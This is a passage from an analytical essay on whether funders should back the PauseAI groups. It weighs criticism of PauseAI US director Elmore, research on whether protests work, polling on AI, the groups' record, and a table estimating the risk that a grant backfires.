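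Habryka has his own grievance against Open Philanthropy, which had stopped funding everything Lightcone did apart from LessWrong, and he believes Open Philanthropy's overall effect on the world is bad. Muehlhauser disputed some of Habryka's factual claims, including his estimate that Good Ventures supplied at least 95 per cent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Habryka conceded that the share might be substantially lower in AI governance, the area that matters most for Elmore.

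Another commenter in the 2024 discussion was more tolerant of political caution than Habryka but also disappointed with Open Philanthropy. The commenter had seen it try to block or restrain several efforts to explain AI's dangers plainly to policymakers, and expected it to say that the people involved were too inexperienced. The commenter thought the problem had eased over time, and also blamed some of Open Philanthropy's choices on a bias towards trusting AI companies. Inexperience, reputation and trust in the companies could all have counted against the same applicant.

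Habryka's theory covers more cases than Elmore's. It can account for the reluctance to fund conservative policy groups, from which Anthropic had nothing obvious to gain. But that doesn't prove Elmore's theory wrong, since both theories predict that Open Philanthropy would avoid a protest outside Anthropic's office. Timing is also a problem for Habryka's theory, because Elmore hasn't said when in 2023 the conversation took place, and if it was in the spring, it came before the change he describes.

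### The complaint about Elmore's conduct

By 2026 some people in AI safety cited Elmore's treatment of people as a simpler reason not to give to PauseAI US. In the comments on the appeal by da Rui and Fournes, Dave Kasten, who works in the field, urged potential donors to read her X account first, since she had written that her tweets "do represent the worldview PauseAI US is trying to evince". He said he had asked both PauseAI organisations several times to stand up against her personal attacks on him and others, and that they had refused.

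Kasten said Elmore repeatedly berated him for going to a conference that Anthropic employees also attended, compared him to a supporter of slavery and speculated about his psychology. He also objected to her attacks on Amanda Askell of Anthropic, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and staff at Americans for Responsible Innovation. He wrote that he would never give PauseAI US a dollar while she was there, though he had told some people that donating made sense given their own values. In a later discussion, a reader who had looked up the exchange thought Elmore had reasonably taken one of Kasten's posts as friendly to the AI companies. Kasten replied that the post was a joke and that the reader was ignoring the comparison to slavery.

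Caleb Biddulph, a reader looking for places to donate, spent a while reading Elmore's account after Kasten's warning and liked much of it. Biddulph didn't agree with everything she said about people who sincerely want to do good, but thought it useful for someone to make them ask whether they were complicit in evil. Biddulph even counted her hostility to Anthropic in the group's favour, wanting to support something that would not soon receive large amounts of Anthropic's money.

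Alvaro Cuba, the development director of PauseAI US, welcomed this description and said that without voices like Elmore's, people who join AI companies hear almost nothing but praise on X. In another reply, staff said the organisation's top priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional offices in their home districts, not Elmore's posts. They also defended her view that joining an AI company is morally wrong, and extended it to people in sales and design. One reader called this a dishonest deflection, because Kasten's complaint also covered how she treated people outside the companies.

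Around September 2026 PauseAI Global publicly withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership. It said it would point out harmful actions but condemned attacks on people's character, which it considered incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. Several readers who disliked Elmore's behaviour thought this rule went too far, since the public has good reason to ask whether the head of an AI company is trustworthy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, didn't endorse all of the reasoning either, but said he would be frantic to cut ties if he were in PauseAI Global's position. He wants AI development stopped as much as Elmore does, so his reaction can't be due to sympathy for the companies.

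Elmore doesn't accept that she should be gentler to win support. She wrote on X that "there is no 'right' way to deliver this vital critique" because the people who need to hear it are doing wrong. In an earlier argument on the EA Forum, she told a critic that he couldn't threaten to take away support he was already withholding. She said he should want to know whether grassroots advocacy worked, no matter how much she annoyed him. Another reader replied that he had already made personal sacrifices to work on AI and had helped on a project arguing for grassroots work.

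None of these critics speaks for Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving. The posts that Kasten cited date from about the end of 2025 onwards, so they can't explain a refusal in 2023, though they may matter more to funders now. One commenter on the split suspected that PauseAI Global was trying to placate large funders and their political allies, whom PauseAI US had greatly angered. The commenter also said that SFF had ruled out funding any advocacy, or anything resembling a call for violence, even a joke in which a fictional character makes one. According to the commenter, SFF had told PauseAI Global that it couldn't have money for that reason. If this is true, the ban on advocacy would have excluded both PauseAI groups no matter how politely Elmore behaved.

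## Whether protest and public pressure would repay the money

Even if everyone at Open Philanthropy answered Elmore honestly and without regard to Anthropic, they would still have to decide whether a dollar spent on protests does more good than one spent on research or expert lobbying.

### What the advocates expect to buy

PauseAI Global's theory of public pressure starts with a politician who already agrees with the group. At its conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, supported the group's position but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes conclude that experts have made the argument well enough, and that politicians now need voters who will reward them for acting on it. A constituent's letter counts even if it isn't eloquent, because the writer took the trouble to send it and may remember the answer at the next election.

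They think a treaty needs visible public support, agreement among experts and leaders, political will in several major powers, a technical plan, and an organisation that can turn a sudden crisis into public pressure. They leave winning over experts and writing the technical plan to others. They want money now because nobody can build a movement in the week after a disaster.

PauseAI US relies more on shifting the Overton window, hoping that its demand for a halt will make a request for safety audits look modest. This would be a positive radical flank effect, in which a movement's more demanding wing increases support for its moderates, though the wing can also reduce that support. Elmore has complained that people in EA see her strategy only as a long shot at a treaty. If she is right that it has other ways to succeed, a donor can doubt the treaty and still give. But her view makes failure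 hard to recognise, because PauseAI US could claim some credit for almost any safety law that passed.

### The objections and PauseAI's replies

In 2024 an EA Forum reader asked Elmore whether public campaigning would turn AI into a party-political fight. She replied that PauseAI US was firmly bipartisan, and that a harder political climate was a reason to stay and argue. Her reply describes the group's intentions, but other supporters can make a cause partisan. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who ran a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, wrote in March that AI had not become a strongly polarising issue. Since then Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, both on the American left, have proposed a bill for a pause. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the organisers' page for a protest on 20 October, lists the Women's March and the climate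 group Sunrise Movement as partners. PauseAI US has also endorsed a milder bill from a Republican and a Democrat.

A related worry is that the movement's message will drift away from extinction. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. To keep its message consistent, PauseAI Global uses a charter, shared talking points and a brand licence that it can withdraw from a national group. Marchers also sometimes correct each other. Scott Alexander's *Open Thread 428* describes a 2026 march in San Francisco where someone started chanting "You will not replace us!", a slogan best known from the white nationalist march in Charlottesville in 2017, and the others shushed them.

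PauseAI US worries less about mixed motives. Elmore welcomes artists, actors and climate activists because she thinks a pause would help with all their concerns. The essay *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* goes further, arguing that general hostility can slow unsafe work through bad press and companies' fear of punishment, even without bans or mass protests. If so, drift does less harm than critics fear, but donors also have less reason to pay an organisation to create hostility that already exists.

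A LessWrong reader passed on a different objection from a private group chat, which was that once a movement has created political will, better-organised interests may use it to write rules that entrench the AI companies. PauseAI Global answered that a single precise demand makes it easier to notice when someone substitutes a weaker one. Another reader replied that the objection would count against almost any attempt at regulation. That seems right, though the person who raised the objection thought private negotiation was harder for such interests to take over than a public campaign.

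Protest can also reduce access to influential people. Fournes says that people like the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio deliberately keep some distance from PauseAI to protect a middle position. He sees this as a division of labour, in which policy groups tailor the pitch to officials while PauseAI organises voters. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, broadly supported PauseAI but wondered whether its reputation was putting people off, since FLI's statement on superintelligence had attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI. Fournes attributed the difference to FLI's greater reach, noting that it spent $17 million in 2024. Neither can tell how much of the difference was due to PauseAI's reputation and how much to FLI's spending.

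Even supporters estimate that the odds of a treaty are low. One Australian volunteer first put the chance at about 15 per cent and now puts it higher, but still well below 50. Another reader was reluctant to donate because PauseAI Global doesn't operate in the United States or China, where companies build the most advanced systems. He guessed that a treaty was three times as likely to come from American politicians as from Australian ones, but admitted he had no evidence for the number. His objection is a reason to prefer PauseAI US to the federation. Da Rui and Fournes reply that organised voters would help any serious safety policy, and that believing a pause is impossible makes it harder to achieve.

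### What research on protest has found

The effect of a protest is hard to measure because people protest most where support is already growing. Some economists address this problem by comparing places where it rained unexpectedly on the day of a protest with places where it stayed dry, since bad weather keeps people at home.

*Do Protests Work?* (Dickens, 2025) reviews five studies that used the weather in this way. One of the strongest covers the Tea Party, a conservative movement that held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. Andreas Madestam and colleagues compared 2,758 counties and found that rain on the day lowered the Republican share of the vote in a later election by about 1.5 percentage points. They estimated that each additional protester added about 12.6 Republican votes, apparently by raising turnout rather than changing minds. To check that the result didn't just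 reflect a pattern in the weather, they repeated the test with rain on 627 other dates and found as large an effect on almost none of them.

The study of the first Earth Day, in 1970, is closer to what PauseAI wants because it measured public opinion. In surveys from 1977 to 1993, people in places where it had rained that day were less supportive of environmental protection. A similar study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests failed its own check, since rain in six of nine periods without such protests also seemed to predict votes. Dickens left that study out of his combined estimate.

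Omar Wasow's work on the Black-led protests of the 1960s is the main warning. Using differences in rainfall, he estimated that violent protests cut the Democratic share of the white vote by about 5.6 percentage points. He also found that peaceful protests helped, but he found this by comparing similar counties, some of which may already have been moving towards the Democrats.

Dickens combined the Tea Party study with one on the 2017 Women's March. On average, an extra 1 per cent of the population at a protest raised the vote share of the side the protesters favoured by about 12 percentage points. He then recalculated the effect as if, for each of the two studies, another had gone unpublished because it found no effect. The estimate fell to 6.4 points and was no longer statistically significant. He still thought it 90 per cent likely that protests work in some contexts. He had donated to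 PauseAI US, and he disclosed that he would prefer to find that protests work.

These results only partly apply to a pause campaign. Every protest in the weather studies was large, American and nationwide, and Dickens notes that the protesters' aims can't have been far outside the Overton window. He thinks a more radical demand might be more likely to backfire. The effect also depends on turnout, so if 1,000 pause marchers were each as effective as a Tea Party protester, they would move about 12,600 votes, and no major party supports a pause. The studies measured votes and attitudes, but donors to PauseAI are paying for policy changes. Social Change Lab, whose earlier review Dickens was checking, had low confidence that protests influence policy or what policymakers believe.

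Experiments on radical flanks are even less encouraging for PauseAI US. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published the results of online experiments about the animal rights and climate movements. Participants supported a moderate group more when the same movement also had a radical one, but this effect came from the radicals' tactics, not their demands. PauseAI US has a radical demand but insists on lawful tactics, so it may produce little of this effect. Elmore would have good reasons to keep the tactics lawful, but the finding weakens the claim that asking for a halt makes audits look moderate.

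*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of which messages might mobilise people. Among its 1,063 respondents, risks to jobs and children had the most potential to do so, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. PauseAI Global already uses jobs to introduce people to the subject, in a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job". This may recruit more people, but it makes drift more likely.

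### What voters want, and how much they care

In a poll reported for the Associated Press in October, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the speed was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The concern crossed party lines.

Support for a pause depends on the question asked. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), more than two-thirds of voters favoured the bill, which would also ban superintelligence. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in the same month that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. PauseAI's proposal could count as either slowing or stopping, because it would stop the training of more powerful systems but leave existing ones in use.

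Polls are worse at measuring how much people care. In the AP's poll, about eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same about protecting workers. These answers don't show that anyone would change their vote over either issue.

When an Australian volunteer first met with a politician's staff, the staff said no constituent had ever raised the subject of AI's harms, even though surveys showed that about four-fifths of people were worried about them. The anecdote is good support for PauseAI's claim that public concern exists but nobody has organised it. However, a survey costs much less than a movement, and the CeSIA commenter thought a survey could itself persuade some legislators and candidates.

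### What the groups have done so far

PauseAI US says on its donation page that it has founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states, held 194 meetings with lawmakers and prompted over 5,000 calls and emails. That is a lot for a staff of three, but these figures measure activity and don't show whether any lawmaker changed position. The group also says that 500 calls went towards stopping Congress from overriding state AI laws. Many other organisations opposed that measure, so nobody can say how much the calls mattered.

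PauseAI Global's best evidence that it changed a company's behaviour comes from Britain. Its chapter there organised an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which 60 policymakers signed. The news article about the letter established that the company hadn't given the UK's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The timing suggests the letter may have helped, although Google may have planned to give early access anyway.

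The federation's account of its London march in February 2026 is less reliable. About 300 people took part, along with groups concerned about AI's present harms. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that at the citizens' assembly afterwards, people who had come because of those harms arrived at the demand for a pause on their own. Someone who attended said this was wrong. By their account, participants sat at tables of about eight and listed their concerns, and the organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march. The attendee saw no sign that anyone had changed their mind, and added that PauseAI's speaker hadn't mentioned existential risk. The attendee was sympathetic to the group and was thinking of donating, so donors have reason to be cautious about the group's descriptions of its own influence.

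Then, in September 2026, tens of thousands of people signed up to the British campaign within days, according to a local newspaper report, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). Its first protest, in 2023, had drawn two people. The sign-ups followed news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings from within the industry, and Miller, the British group's director, said the message had suddenly clicked. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that PauseAI drew about 1,000 people to a rally on 21 November, which the group called its largest yet.

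Both sides can cite this evidence. PauseAI had predicted that events would bring in crowds and that somebody needed to be ready for them. But most recruits came because of the news, and at most about one in twenty of those who signed up marched in November, even assuming every marcher was a new supporter. Political allies have also started to appear. *Go Mobilize*, an essay comparing the early pause protests with those against genetically modified crops, named the lack of such allies as a key obstacle. Sanders and Casar have partly removed it, though there is no evidence that PauseAI persuaded them.

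### The attack on Altman and the order to Anthropic

In April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman 2026) reported that the suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server, including one that said it was "time to actually act". PauseAI said that none explicitly called for violence and that he had never been a member. Elmore pointed out that the server belonged to the global group and said her own group vets its volunteers.

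Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of both PauseAI and Stop AI, said that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody advocates violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing people who want regulation with people who want to destroy technology. The man's 34 messages on a public server over two years don't make PauseAI responsible for his alleged actions, but Weiss-Blatt's concern applies whether or not he was a member. A funder would have to accept some risk that a stranger does something terrible and newspapers link him to the grantee through his chat history. The wider cause seems to have survived so far, since most Americans still thought AI was moving too fast six months later.

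The second event challenges PauseAI's theory more directly. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The CeSIA commenter saw no public campaign behind the order and suggested people with access to the White House might have far more influence than a movement.

Fournes conceded that governments can act without public pressure, but he argued that they won't agree to a lasting international pause without it, because a pause would go against both a powerful industry and their own wish to lead in AI. He added that one official can undo another's overnight decision just as quickly. Anthropic's models were back by 1 July, which supported that point. But the order showed that a government could restrict a leading AI company within a day, which makes gaining access to a few officials look like a strong alternative use of the money.

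### Small protests and the people who stayed away

Elmore thinks critics in EA helped create the evidence they use against her. Around the turn of 2026, she wrote that they wouldn't come to her protests and that they then cited the small turnout as a reason to dismiss both protesting and the pause itself.

Elmore has a point about the early protests. When only a few dozen people attended, another fifty would have changed how the event looked, and the EA groups around San Francisco could have supplied them. But EA is too small to supply the numbers for a national movement, and the crowds of 2026 grew because of the news, not because EAs changed their minds. By then, their absence can't have been the main limit on turnout.

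The argument works better for money. If a group has achieved little because it has no money, funders can't justify refusing it by pointing to its record. A fair comparison would use results per dollar, and PauseAI Global has done a good deal on its small budget. That doesn't show what it would do with a larger one. Fournes is more than 80 per cent confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement in under two years, but nobody has tried it.

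### How the risk of backfire changes the answer

These figures are illustrative, and nobody in the dispute has proposed them. A funder considering a $1 million grant to a pause group sees a 20 per cent chance that it would do as much good as $10 million of the funder's usual AI safety grants. That chance is worth $2 million, or $1 million after subtracting the cost of the grant. The grant might also backfire by making AI safety a partisan issue or linking it with violence, and if it neither succeeds nor backfires, it has no effect.

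| Chance of backfire | Net value if a backfire does $10 million of harm | Net value if it does $20 million of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +$1 million | +$1 million |
| 5% | +$0.5 million | $0 |
| 10% | $0 | −$1 million |
| 20% | −$1 million | −$3 million |

Dickens's review contains estimates at both ends of this range. He found that the chance of a protest losing votes for its own side was close to zero when he pooled only the peaceful protests, and about 20 per cent when he added the violent protests of the 1960s. His figures come from a handful of studies of American protests and don't measure the risk for PauseAI. But a funder who expects the movement to stay peaceful could reasonably make this grant, and one who expects more attacks like the one on Altman's home could reasonably refuse it. The chance of success matters just as much. If the funder raised its estimate of that chance from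 20 to 30 per cent, the grant would break even at a 20 per cent risk of a $10 million backfire.
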